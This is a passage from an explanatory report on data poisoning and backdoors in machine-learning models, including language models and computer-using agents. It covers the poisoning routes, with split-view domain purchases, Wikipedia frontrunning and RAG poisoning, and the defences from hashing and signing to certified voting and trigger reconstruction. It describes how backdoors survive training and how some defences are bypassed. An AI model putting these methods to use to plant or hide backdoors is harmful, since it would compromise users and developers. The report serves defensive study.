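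They also simulated safety training. Since German replies stood in for bad behaviour, they fine-tuned the poisoned models to answer German questions in English. About 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and similar training cut it almost to zero in Pythia. This is encouraging, but the researchers aimed the examples at the behaviour they had planted, and a developer who does not know what a backdoor does cannot target corrective training so precisely.

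Souly and colleagues report that, in earlier work by Zhang and colleagues, a backdoor that made models produce gibberish survived fine-tuning, but backdoors that unlocked harmful answers mostly did not.

In the most direct test so far, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues pre-trained three models on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then trained the models on only clean data to act as agents that operate a computer by typing commands. This training had three stages: worked examples, comparisons between better and worse answers, and practice on tasks that software could check. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program of the attacker's choice.

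The team tried two triggers. One was a rare string of characters that the attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it. The other was an ordinary-looking file path containing a company's name, which could occur in a user's own request. The table gives the share of prompts containing a trigger for which the finished agent produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts.

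| Model size | Ordinary file path | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion parameters | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion parameters | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Allowing 32 attempts makes the percentages look high. An attack that worked in only 8% of independent attempts would succeed at least once in 32 about 93% of the time. Hu and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that a deployed agent would meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. Clean training did little to weaken the backdoor. In the largest model, the file-path attack scored 92.0% after the first stage and 92.7% after the last. The poisoned models also performed as well as clean ones on standard tests, and they never produced the command on ordinary command-line tasks without the trigger.

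These results partly address the objection that a backdoor in pre-training data would not last, but they do not replicate the 250-document finding. The experiment used far more poison, about 500,000 documents at the 0.1% rate. In a single run with 2,500 documents and the rare string, the 4-billion-parameter agent produced the command on only 1.4% of prompts. All three models were also trained on the same amounts of clean text and poison, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the training data. The results suggest that planting an action useful to the attacker takes much more data than planting gibberish, at least if the attacker wants it to work reliably.

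Model size had the opposite effect in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), by Graf and colleagues. They added posts to public discussion pages in the training data to make models favour one of two named entities. With 0.1% of tokens poisoned, a model with 65 million parameters favoured the promoted entity 73.9% of the time, compared with 55.3% for a clean model. After instruction tuning, the figures were 63.9% and 56.5%, so about 40% of the effect remained. In models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters, less than 15% remained.

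The two experiments measured different things, which may explain why their results disagree. Instruction tuning includes many ordinary questions, which could easily shift a general preference between two names, but it is less likely to include anything resembling a hidden trigger. Neither team tested a model near the size of the leading commercial systems, so it is unknown which trend would hold at that size.

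### Changing pages after indexing and before a snapshot

Writing 250 documents is easy, but the attacker also has to get them into the training set. Anthropic argues that access was already the main obstacle, since anyone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) had already described two ways to get that guarantee. Both work because a page can change after someone checks it and before someone copies it.

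Split-view poisoning exploits datasets that consist of links. Publishers of large image collections often release a list of web addresses with captions, because storing the pictures would be expensive or raise copyright and privacy problems. Each user then downloads the pictures, sometimes years later. Meanwhile, some of the domain names in the list expire, and anyone who buys one can choose what later users download from it but cannot change the captions.

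In 2023, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of either of two image lists, LAION-400M or COYO-700M, for $60 a year. LAION-400M lists about 400 million images, so that share is about 40,000 images, far more than an attacker needs. Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images in a private copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it to match pictures with captions. The model misclassified a chosen picture in 60% of trials. In a second test, also with 1,000 images, they got a safety filter to mark a chosen picture as unsafe more than 90% of the time.

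New datasets are vulnerable too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and on the day it was released, an attacker could have bought the domains behind 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000. To find out whether people still downloaded the older lists, the researchers bought six expired domains from each of ten datasets and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads they could have poisoned, and returned only error messages.

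Frontrunning targets datasets built from scheduled copies of a changing website. Wikipedia does not allow developers to crawl its live pages, but it publishes full snapshots twice a month. Editors often undo vandalism within minutes, but a snapshot permanently keeps whatever an article contained when the copying program reached it. Because that program worked through the articles in a predictable order, Carlini and colleagues could usually estimate when it would copy a given article to within about 30 minutes.

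They calculated from records of past edits that a well-timed attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of the articles in English Wikipedia. The figure for other languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. They made no edits themselves, and they concede that limits on editing speed and bans on offending accounts would probably keep a real attacker well below these levels. The potential amount is still large compared with what the later experiments needed. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that 6.5% of Wikipedia would make up about 0.27% of Dolma, a public collection of pre-training text.

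Both routes are harder to use now, but neither is fully closed. After the researchers' warning, six of the ten datasets added cryptographic hashes, which reveal whether a file has changed, and the most popular download tool added an option to check them. Hashes protect only users who check them, however, and three large datasets released after the first version of the paper had none. Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the frontrunning problem. Carlini and colleagues proposed copying articles in random order or waiting for corrections before releasing a snapshot, but they do not report that Wikimedia adopted either change.

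In a third route, the attacker publishes the poison openly and waits for a crawler, a program that collects web pages, to copy it. This doesn't depend on timing or expired domains. Hashes don't help, because the page was already poisoned when the dataset's compiler first saw it. Carlini and colleagues point out that a general crawl of the web has no trusted original to compare against. The discussion posts in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* use this route, and Hu and colleagues cite that work as evidence that such content can get through realistic data-collection systems. The attacker can't be certain the poison will reach the training set, since developers discard much of what they crawl, but can compensate by posting in more places.

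### Medical misinformation without a trigger

False claims in training data can do harm without a trigger or special formatting. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, January 2025), Alber, Yang, Alyakin and colleagues simulated an attack on The Pile, a widely used collection of training text, by inserting false medical information. Even a small amount of misinformation produced models that could endanger patients.

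*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* compared medical topics that the researchers poisoned with others that they left alone as controls. Its supplement shows that terms related to depression, strokes and blood pressure are among the most frequent in the dataset, while the names of specific drugs are among the rarest. Most of the medical concepts come from PubMed, a collection of biomedical papers and abstracts that is harder for a stranger to edit than an open web page. But a rarely mentioned drug may be an easier target than a common disease, because the dataset contains less other text about it to counter a false claim.

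According to *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, poisoned models could produce more harmful statements and still do well on common benchmarks. A benchmark with a few hundred questions may never mention the drug that a false claim is about.

Alber and colleagues therefore screened what the models wrote instead of using test scores. They used knowledge graphs, databases that store facts as links between named things, such as that a drug treats a disease. Their algorithm compares the medical relationships in a model's output with those in the graph. If a poisoned model recommends a drug for a disease and the graph has no such link, the algorithm can flag the statement for review.

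This method works without access to the training data or knowledge of who poisoned it. But its accuracy depends on the graph, so it may flag a recent treatment as misinformation if the graph does not yet include it. And because it screens answers after the model has produced them, the false association stays in the model's parameters and can affect any application that runs the model without the check.

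### Poisoned models and retrieval databases

Developers share trained models through public repositories, and whoever uploads one may have controlled all of its training. An attacker in that position can use as much poisoned data as they like or edit the parameters directly. They don't need to slip documents into anyone else's dataset, so the number of documents required hardly matters.

Gu and colleagues' experiment with Swedish traffic signs showed that such a backdoor can survive retraining by the person who downloads the model. Souly and colleagues describe a similar result for language models. Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned backdoors into a model from Anthropic's Claude family, and the backdoors survived standard post-training, particularly in larger models.

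A downloaded model can also contain conventional malware, because some file formats let the uploader include code that runs when the victim opens the file. Malware scanners can look for such code, but they can't detect a backdoor in the model's parameters, which consists only of numbers. Counts of "malicious models" are therefore a poor measure of poisoning unless they separate malicious code from backdoors.

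An attacker can also poison the documents a model consults, without changing the model itself. Many chatbots search a database before they answer and add the passages they find to the user's question. A hospital's chatbot, for example, might search its treatment guidelines. If an attacker plants a document that the search ranks highly for a certain question, the model may repeat the document's false answer.

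*From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of threats to generative AI, reports that an attack called PoisonedRAG succeeded more than 90% of the time with five planted documents per question. This figure isn't directly comparable to the 250 documents in the pre-training experiment, which tested a different attack. Each set of five documents affects one question, so an attacker who wanted to corrupt the answers to 100 questions would need about 500.

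The survey treats this as data poisoning, although, like prompt injection, it leaves the model's parameters unchanged. The false answers can begin as soon as the system adds the documents to its database, and they stop when someone finds and deletes the documents. The attacker can also insert instructions instead of false facts. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* describes such instructions as often a more pressing risk than poisoned training data for systems that retrieve documents or act as agents.

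### Attacks outside the laboratory

All of these results come from researchers who attacked their own models or private copies of datasets. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale training set. Since split-view poisoning had been possible for years, they searched two image datasets for signs of past attacks, looking for domains that had changed hands and now served different pictures from the ones originally listed.

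A domain-name speculator had acquired one of the domains that hosted images for Conceptual Captions, a dataset of 3.3 million images, and answered every request for a picture with an advertisement. Anyone who downloaded the dataset then would have trained on advertisements with unrelated captions, but apparently nobody had intended to corrupt a model.

LAION-400M was harder to search because so much of the web changes for innocent reasons. By August 2022, about 183 million of its images differed from the originals. The researchers inspected a few thousand of the affected domains. Some were for sale and many still belonged to their first owners, but none looked malicious.

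Criminals already use the same methods for other purposes. Carlini and colleagues list cases in which attackers bought expired domains to spread malware, steal data or take over email addresses. Vandals also edit Wikipedia every day. An attacker who wanted to poison a dataset would only need to apply these techniques to pages that model developers copy.

The lack of known cases is weak evidence that none have occurred. Victims may never notice a backdoor, and the search for split-view attacks covered only two datasets and ended in 2022. That search could not have found a malicious edit preserved in a Wikipedia snapshot, a false claim on a discussion page or poisoned examples in a company's private fine-tuning data.

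## How can poisoned data be kept out before training?

The NSA's information sheet *AI Data Security* (May 2025) gives advice on keeping poisoned documents out of training sets. The NSA wrote it with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and the national cyber security centres of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA's alert *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* encourages defence suppliers, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to follow the advice, but does not require it.

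### Three risk areas and ten practices

The agencies sort the risks to data into three areas:

- data supply chain: an organisation takes in data, or a model, that someone else has already corrupted
- maliciously modified data: attackers insert false or misleading examples (the agencies also cover honest faults here, such as duplicates and missing documentation)
- data drift: the data a model meets in use gradually comes to differ from its training data, for instance because a supplier switches from miles to kilometres

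Operators may confuse drift with an attack. The agencies advise them to check how fast accuracy declines, since a slow decline suggests drift and a sudden one suggests an attack. This rule suits crude availability poisoning, but operators would not notice a backdoor this way because it hardly changes ordinary accuracy. A patient attacker could also imitate drift by adding false records slowly.

The ten general practices fall into five groups by what they do.

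| Purpose | Practices, with the agencies' numbering |
|---|---|
| Establish where data came from | 1. Use reliable sources and track provenance |
| Reveal changes | 2. Check integrity with hashes; 3. Sign datasets and revisions |
| Restrict who can read or alter data | 4. Use trusted computing infrastructure; 5. Classify data and control access; 6. Encrypt data; 7. Use certified storage; 9. Erase old drives securely |
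| Limit what data reveals about people | 8. Use privacy techniques, such as replacing real details with realistic invented ones |
| Keep protection up to date | 10. Repeat risk assessments |

The first two groups and the access controls provide most of the protection against poisoning. Encryption stops a thief from reading stolen records, but someone with a valid account can still add false ones. The agencies also recommend statistical filtering, which flags suspicious examples without checking their origin.

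Another suggestion is to add enough clean data to outnumber the poisoned data and dilute its effect. This helps against general damage, but Souly and colleagues found that it does little to weaken a backdoor.

The sheet appears to be unrevised, since the copy on the Australian Cyber Security Centre's website (2025) still gives 23 May 2025 as its last update. However, the centre has issued companion guidance on AI supply chains, which seven other agencies, including the NSA, have endorsed. A list of changes to that guidance, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), shows that the March 2026 update added advice on quarantine. The guidance advises organisations to hold outside data on isolated systems and scan it for malicious content and poisoning before moving it to their own systems.

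The Australian Cyber Security Centre also states in the companion guidance that joint reporting on AI data security has confirmed that adversaries are already poisoning training data. If this refers to the May 2025 sheet, the evidence is thin, because the sheet describes such attacks as viable threats but names no incident. The centre also mentions research in which several organisations reported being victims, but it doesn't describe what happened to them.

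### Hashes, signatures and provenance records

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short code. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 256-bit code, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same code, but changing a single diagnosis in a file of patient records gives a completely different one. Finding another file that matches a given code by trial and error would take around 2^256 attempts, a 78-digit number.

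Suppose a partner clinic sends the hospital a file of records with its hash. The hospital recomputes the hash when the file arrives, and a mismatch means the file changed in transit. But an attacker who can replace the file may also be able to replace the hash.

Digital signatures close this gap. The clinic keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. It uses the private key to calculate a signature from the file's hash, and the hospital uses the public key to check that the signature matches that hash. Without the private key, an attacker cannot produce a valid signature for an altered file.

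The hospital must also be sure that the public key belongs to the clinic, so the agencies encourage organisations to use certificate authorities, trusted third parties that vouch for who owns a key. They also recommend signature methods that should withstand quantum computers, and want anyone who revises a dataset to sign the new version.

A signature covers only one version of a file. To trace data through many changes, the agencies recommend an append-only record, to which people can add entries but in which they cannot alter old ones. One common design puts the hash of each entry into the next:

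- entry 1: the clinic's records arrive (hash of the file)
- entry 2: the hospital removes duplicates (hash of the new file, hash of entry 1)
- entry 3: a clerk corrects 40 diagnoses (hash of the new file, hash of entry 2)

If an insider rewrites entry 1, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 2. To hide the change, the insider would have to rewrite every later entry too, and anyone who had kept a copy of the latest hash would still notice. The agencies want trainers to verify the database's certificate whenever they use it for training and, if the check fails, to abort the training and audit the whole database. They concede that organisations sometimes need to delete old material, which is hard to reconcile with a record that only allows additions.

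Access controls determine who can add or change data. The hospital could, for example, let a clinic's account add records for that clinic's own patients but not edit anyone else's. This limits, but does not prevent, the damage from a stolen account. In the kidney-disease example, the attacker's false records come from an authorised account, and if that account can also use the clinic's private key, the records carry a valid signature. Once staff discover a few false records, they can use the provenance record to find everything else the account sent, remove it and retrain the model.

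### Checking files from a list of web addresses

Against split-view poisoning, where an attacker buys an expired domain on a dataset's list of links, Carlini and colleagues proposed the defence that the agencies adopted:

1. The curator downloads each picture, computes its hash *h*, and publishes the address, the caption and *h*.
2. The trainer later downloads whatever the address now serves and computes its hash *h*′.
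3. If *h*′ equals *h*, the trainer keeps the picture. Otherwise the trainer drops it.

The check compares the picture only with the one the curator saw, so the outcome depends on when the picture changed.

| What happened | Do the hashes match? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody changed the picture | Yes | The trainer keeps a good picture |
| An attacker bought the domain after curation and replaced the picture | No | The trainer drops the poison |
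| The site's owner resized the picture after curation | No | The trainer drops a good picture |
| An attacker poisoned the picture before the curator's visit | Yes | The trainer keeps the poison |

Harmless changes are very common. Carlini and colleagues had the original files from a 2018 download of Conceptual Captions and downloaded the images again from the same addresses in 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A trainer who enforced the hash check would have dropped 1.8 million images, or 62% of those still online. Almost all of them were probably harmless, since the researchers searched this dataset for attacks and found none.

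A perceptual hash would save many of these images because it stays much the same when someone resizes or compresses a picture. COYO-700M comes with such hashes. But an attacker can design a poisoned picture to match the original's hash, so perceptual hashes offer little protection against deliberate changes.

The trainer's software also has to check the hashes. PubFig and FaceScrub, two older face datasets, already had hashes, but when Carlini and colleagues examined the six most popular download scripts for each, they found only one per dataset that could verify them. The hashes must also cover the images themselves. One version of LAION-5B had hashes of the image addresses and captions, which cannot detect a change to the image.

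The method assumes that the curator is honest and that everyone receives the same list. An attacker who controls the curator's systems could send one customer a different list with matching hashes. Carlini and colleagues suggest recording the entries in a public log, so that customers can compare their lists with one another's.

Hashes don't prevent frontrunning, because the Wikipedia snapshot itself contains the poison. The agencies instead adopt Carlini and colleagues' proposals to copy articles in random order or hold the snapshot back for review. The researchers calculated that copying articles in random order over 24 hours would protect about 90% of them from a randomly timed edit, because English Wikipedia's editors take 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism. They also calculated that holding the snapshot back for a day would let editors reverse 90% of the vandalism that they eventually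 catch, compared with 50% after five minutes. Both figures depend on editors recognising a bad edit, and the agencies acknowledge that some edits may look valid to a human reviewer and still affect a model.

### Promises from suppliers, and what web developers can deliver

Because hashes cannot show that data was clean to begin with, the agencies also ask suppliers to vouch for it. Dataset curators should be able to certify, to the best of their ability, that a dataset contained no malicious or inaccurate material when it was published. Developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models that other organisations adapt, should certify that their training data contained nothing known to be compromised. Customers should "strongly consider" requiring a formal certificate before they use a dataset or foundation model.

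The word "known" greatly weakens the second promise, since a developer who never searched for poison could make it honestly. The first promise is stronger but hard to keep at web scale. LAION-2B-en, for example, lists about 2.3 billion images. A person viewing one per second, day and night, would need 74 years to see them all and could still miss pixel changes too small to notice.

More detailed records would give customers something to check. The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to require an AI bill of materials, which lists a system's components, to prefer models whose list includes the sources of their training data, and to write security requirements into contracts. The Atlantic Council's *Securing AI Data Supply Chain* (2025) calls this general approach "Know Your Supplier" and recommends it for all the data an AI system depends on, not only the text used to train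 chatbots.

Crawled web text has no supplier who could sign a certificate for it, so the agencies suggest checking for consensus across sources. For example, a developer could accept an image and caption only if the pair appears on many different websites, which would force an attacker to poison many sites. This works best for widely repeated information. A strict rule could discard a correct statement about a rarely used drug because it appears on only a few pages, yet accept a false one that a determined attacker has copied to dozens of sites.

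If an organisation lacks the resources to check crawled data properly, the agencies advise against using it until there are better ways to establish trust. For a developer of large language models, that would mean giving up a major source of text. According to *Data Authenticity, Consent, & Provenance for AI are all broken* (2024), 60% of the training data for OpenAI's GPT-3 came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

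Large developers can afford to check more data, but finding the poison is still hard. If clean documents were about as long as the poisoned ones, the 250 that were enough to poison Souly and colleagues' largest model made up about one in 620,000 of its training documents. An automatic filter that removed 99% of the poisoned documents would force an attacker to publish about 25,000 instead of 250, which is more work but feasible with software to generate them.

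The agencies call filtering at this scale "a best-effort endeavor" and consider it impractical for now to prescribe exact methods. Ideally, they would like developers to describe their filters and provide test results. A large developer can do that, and can also hash and sign crawled pages on arrival so that it can detect later changes. But it can't credibly guarantee that the pages were free of poison when its crawler found them.

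### How much provenance public datasets carry

Data can be traced through the supply chain only if people record where it came from, and on the main sharing platform most do not. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) examined Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets. From the 1.92 million models there in August 2025, they selected those with at least one "like" and the models these were derived from, 152,246 in all. They could link only 39,942 (26%) to an identifiable training dataset, even counting datasets listed only for a parent model. Uploaders had given 12,514 dataset names, and the researchers could not find a matching dataset for nearly one in five.

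These figures are based on what uploaders declared, and a model listed with one dataset may have used others. The share among all 1.92 million models could also differ, because the count left out most models with no likes.

Jewitt and colleagues mainly studied whether licences were in order, but licence documents also indicate whether records stay with data as it passes from one user to the next. The documents themselves do not protect against poisoning. Of 1,015 datasets with a permissive licence label, only 2.3% included both the licence text and a copyright notice, compared with 74.2% of the software applications in the study. Of the models trained on datasets that had both, only 28% kept the notice.

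Earlier audits found similar gaps. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023) traced more than 1,800 text datasets and found that popular hosting sites omitted the licence more than 70% of the time and had error rates above 50%. *Data Authenticity, Consent, & Provenance for AI are all broken* attributes the uneven documentation on Hugging Face to loose crowdsourcing. Experts can document datasets more accurately, but their labour is too scarce to cover the whole platform.

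Signatures were even rarer. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed changes in only 132 of 63,182 Hugging Face model repositories (0.21%). That count predates the current signing tools, but *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) cites research describing the site's provenance information as often incomplete and rarely signed.

### Tools for signing datasets and models

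On 4 April 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced free software built for signing models of any format and size. Engineers from Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer lead the project under the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), which later turned the signature format into a standard called OpenSSF Model Signing.

The software can sign models with conventional keys or Sigstore, a service that links a signature to an online identity and records it in a public log. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that the person checking a model supplies the signature, the claimed signer's identity and the service that confirms that identity. The check fails if someone has changed the model's files or the signature belongs to someone else.

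Some large suppliers have adopted the standard. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) notes that NVIDIA signs all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue. But an organisation that compresses a signed model to save memory creates new files, which the original signature does not cover. A signature also proves only who published a model, so a backdoored model can have a valid one.

Tools for datasets have developed more slowly. At the launch, Google (2025) still described signing datasets as a future goal. Three months later, the SciPy conference talk *From Model to Trust* (2025) presented an extension of the method to datasets. *Sentry* (2025) addresses the difficulty of computing hashes for large collections of files. The agencies also recommend content credentials, which are signed information about a file's origin and edits. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine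 Learning* describes how to attach them to training datasets and models.

A customer who receives a signed dataset and a signed model still can't tell whether the developer trained the model on that dataset. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports that there is no efficient way yet to cryptographically tie a model to records of its training data. *Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) proposes that developers enter the hashes of their datasets in a public append-only log before training. This would stop them from changing the record later, but they could still train on different data.

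*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) takes a more ambitious approach to fine-tuning, using zero-knowledge proofs. These let a developer show that a calculation followed stated rules without revealing the data used. The provenance record would establish which datasets the developer was allowed to use, and the proof would show which batches of examples actually changed the model's parameters.

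## How can poisoning be resisted during training or found afterwards?

When poisoned data passes signature and provenance checks, a developer can search the collected data for it, train in a way that limits the influence of a few examples, or examine the finished model for a backdoor. Vassilev and colleagues list defences of each kind and, for most of these defences, describe attacks that evade them.

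### Removing suspicious examples before training

Sanitisation removes suspected poisoned examples from the training set. One early method, RONI, comes from Nelson and colleagues, who also devised the 2008 attack on spam filters. The defender trains the model with and without each new example and rejects the example if accuracy falls.

The centroid classifier shows how RONI can fail. Ten false points at 50 moved the classifier's boundary from 5 to about 7.3, but RONI tests examples one at a time, and a single false point moves the boundary only to about 5.2. Unless the test data contains a point between 5 and about 5.2, accuracy stays the same and RONI accepts the false point. Retraining for every example also takes a lot of computation, although later methods need less.

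Outlier detection would catch all ten false points because they lie far from the genuine A points at 0. An attacker who knows the cut-off can still poison the data with points inside it. If the filter removes A points above 8, moving the boundary as far as ten points at 50 would have takes about 132 false points at 8, which is more than the number of genuine points in the class.

With deep networks, defenders usually look for outliers in the model's features instead of the raw inputs. Activation Clustering groups the training examples by these features. In Gu and colleagues' poisoned traffic-sign data, some images labelled "speed limit" were stop signs with a sticker. A network recognises the altered stop signs by the sticker and the genuine speed-limit signs by their numerals, so the two kinds of image tend to form separate clusters. A reviewer can inspect the smaller cluster.

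Vassilev and colleagues report that neither Activation Clustering nor spectral signatures, a related method, worked against clean-label backdoors in malware classifiers. In general, sanitisation works best when the attacker controls a fairly large share of the data. Attackers therefore face a trade-off, since less poison is harder to find but can weaken the attack. This trade-off is much easier for attackers of language models, since Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough for an attack to work in a training set of about 155 million.

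Attacks on a whole group of inputs are particularly hard to defend against, and Vassilev and colleagues cite an impossibility result by Jagielski and colleagues for such defences. For example, the false kidney-disease records look just like honest records of a rare disease from which patients recover well. A hospital that knows nothing else about the disease cannot tell from the data whether the records are honest.

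### Reducing the influence of poisoned examples

Robust training changes the training algorithm rather than removing suspicious examples from the dataset. With a trimmed loss, the algorithm ignores the examples with the largest losses, on the assumption that poisoned examples fit the general pattern badly. Suppose the hospital's model gives a kidney patient a 0.8 probability of readmission. A false record labelled 0 then has a loss of about 1.61, while a true record labelled 1 has a loss of about 0.22, so the algorithm ignores the false one.

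But it would also drop the genuine record of a patient who unexpectedly stayed well, which could make the model worse at unusual cases. Trimming also works poorly against backdoors. Once the model has learned to associate the disused billing code with a low forecast, it may assign a probability of 0.07 to a false record containing the code. The loss is also about 0.07, lower than for many genuine records, so the algorithm keeps the false record.

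Other methods add random noise during training or combine the votes of several models. Differential privacy, which limits the effect of any one record, can also reduce the effect of poisoning, but it usually makes the model somewhat less accurate.

### A guarantee from voting models

Most of the defences so far guarantee nothing about a particular prediction. A certified defence states how many poisoned examples an attacker could add without changing that prediction, whatever the examples contain. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, obtain such a certificate by dividing up the training data:

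1. A hash function assigns each example to one of *k* parts. The assignment depends only on the example itself, so adding one example never moves another.
2. The developer trains a separate model on each part, fixing the random choices so that the same data always produces the same model.
3. All the models classify a new input, and the class with the most votes wins.

Suppose there are 250 parts. For a certain photograph, 180 models vote "stop sign", 50 vote "speed limit" and the other 20 vote for various other signs. An inserted example lands in one part, so it can change only one model's vote. At worst, that vote moves from "stop sign" to "speed limit", which cuts the lead of 130 by two:

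(180 − 50) / 2 = 65

With 65 insertions, the attacker can at most force a tie at 115 votes each. The certificate therefore covers 65 insertions if ties go to "stop sign", and 64 if they go to "speed limit". Altering an existing example counts as one deletion and one insertion, and it may affect two parts, so the same vote certifies only 32 alterations.

*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) points out that this protection extends to backdoors, provided the trigger would not have fooled the models without poisoning.

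Providing this guarantee lowers accuracy, because each model learns from a small part of the data. The table shows Levine and Feizi's results. The median certificate is the largest attack under which at least half of the test images are guaranteed to still be classified correctly.

| Dataset | Parts | Accuracy without an attack | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (60,000 images) | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
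| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| German traffic signs (39,209 images) | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| German traffic signs | 100 | 55.9% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10, small photographs (50,000 images) | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 44.5% | None |

No certificate can exceed half the number of parts, so a defender who wants a large certificate needs many parts. Using many parts works well on an easy task such as reading digits. On CIFAR-10 with 250 parts, each model sees only about 200 photographs and is right 35% of the time. The models often disagree, so a vote as decisive as 180 to 50 is unusual. With 1,000 parts, overall accuracy is below 50%, so no median certificate exists.

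The results are much better if the attacker can change only the labels. Each model can then learn general features from all the images and use only the labels from its own part. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 parts, this variant reached 89.0% accuracy and a median certificate of 392 changed labels.

Voting adds computation mainly when the model is used. Wang and Feizi trained the voting models on 1.28 million small photographs, making each network narrower to suit its smaller share of the data. Training 16 of them took 2.9 hours in total, compared with 5.3 hours for one large network. But all 16 have to process every new image, so classifying the test set took about six to eight times as long as with the single network.

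*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) describes a later method that uses each part of the training data to train several models and obtains stronger certificates. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a limit on how much poison any training method can tolerate. If the conjecture is true and the developer uses models that learn from as few examples as possible, voting is already within a constant factor of that limit, so there may be little room for further improvement.

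This method would take a prohibitive amount of computation for a large language model. Certifying against 250 poisoned documents requires splitting the training text into at least 500 parts, even if every model votes the same way. The developer would have to train 500 models, each on one five-hundredth of the text, and run all of them for every answer. The method also relies on votes for a fixed set of classes, whereas a chatbot can phrase the same answer in many ways.

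### Robust averaging in federated learning

A coordinator in federated learning cannot search the participants' records for poison, but it can compare their updates. Robust averaging replaces the ordinary average with a rule that a few extreme values cannot dominate, such as the median. In the example with ten hospitals, the attacker's −5.9 lowered the ordinary average to −0.5, but the median is still 0.1, the value that the nine honest hospitals proposed.

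Vassilev and colleagues warn that a motivated attacker can bypass these rules by treating them as one more constraint when designing the update. Suppose the coordinator discards any proposal more than 0.3 away from the median and averages the rest. The attacker can send −0.2, which passes:

(9 × 0.1 − 0.2) / 10 = 0.07

The parameter rises by 0.07 instead of 0.1. The attack has far less effect than before, but the attacker can repeat it in every round. A stricter limit would reduce the effect further, but the coordinator would also start to discard honest updates, which vary because real hospitals have different patients. The coordinator can instead shrink any update above a certain size, which is called clipping. According to Vassilev and colleagues, this usually lowers accuracy and does not fully stop the attack.

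### Searching a finished model

An organisation that downloads a model usually has no training data to sanitise. Trigger reconstruction needs only the model and some ordinary inputs. In the first such method, Neural Cleanse, the defender takes each class in turn and searches for a small patch that makes the model assign any image to that class:

minimise (average loss on the patched images, all labelled with the chosen class) + *λ* × (size of the patch)

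The number *λ* sets how strongly the search favours small patches. In an unpoisoned traffic-sign model, a patch would have to cover much of a stop sign to make the model classify it as a speed-limit sign. In Gu and colleagues' poisoned models, a sticker the size of a Post-it note was enough. If one class needs a far smaller patch than all the others, the defender has reason to suspect a backdoor, and the patch approximates its trigger.

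The search assumes that the trigger is a fixed pattern, which isn't true of a reflection spread across the whole image or a trigger that changes from one image to the next.

In model inspection, defenders look for general differences between clean and backdoored models. In one version, the defender trains thousands of models, some with backdoors, and uses them to train a classifier that tells backdoored models from clean ones. This works for images, speech, tables and text, but training so many models takes a lot of computation.

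Both approaches face a deeper difficulty because, without some assumption about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a natural feature of the data. Vassilev and colleagues cite this finding from Khaddaj and colleagues. If a town put maintenance stickers on all its speed-limit signs, a model trained on unpoisoned data might also learn to rely on the stickers. Khaddaj and colleagues therefore assume that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data, and they search for the training examples that produce it.

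A defender who finds a backdoor can try to repair the model by removing the neurons that respond to the trigger or by training it further on clean data. If the defender still has the training set, a technique called poison forensics can trace a bad output back to the examples that caused it. A provenance record could then identify the account that supplied them.

### The TrojAI tests

The largest test of these methods was TrojAI, a programme of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies. It began in 2020 and is named after "trojan", another word for a backdoor. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes how NIST and its partners trained clean and backdoored models, and research teams wrote programs to tell them apart.

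NIST gave the teams some labelled models for practice and kept the rest secret. The teams submitted their programs, and NIST ran them on the secret models without an internet connection. Teams could submit a new version about every 12 hours and so gradually tune their programs to the test, so NIST held back a further set of models to check for such tuning. In some later rounds, the teams received only one clean and one backdoored model to practise on, which is closer to a real customer's position.

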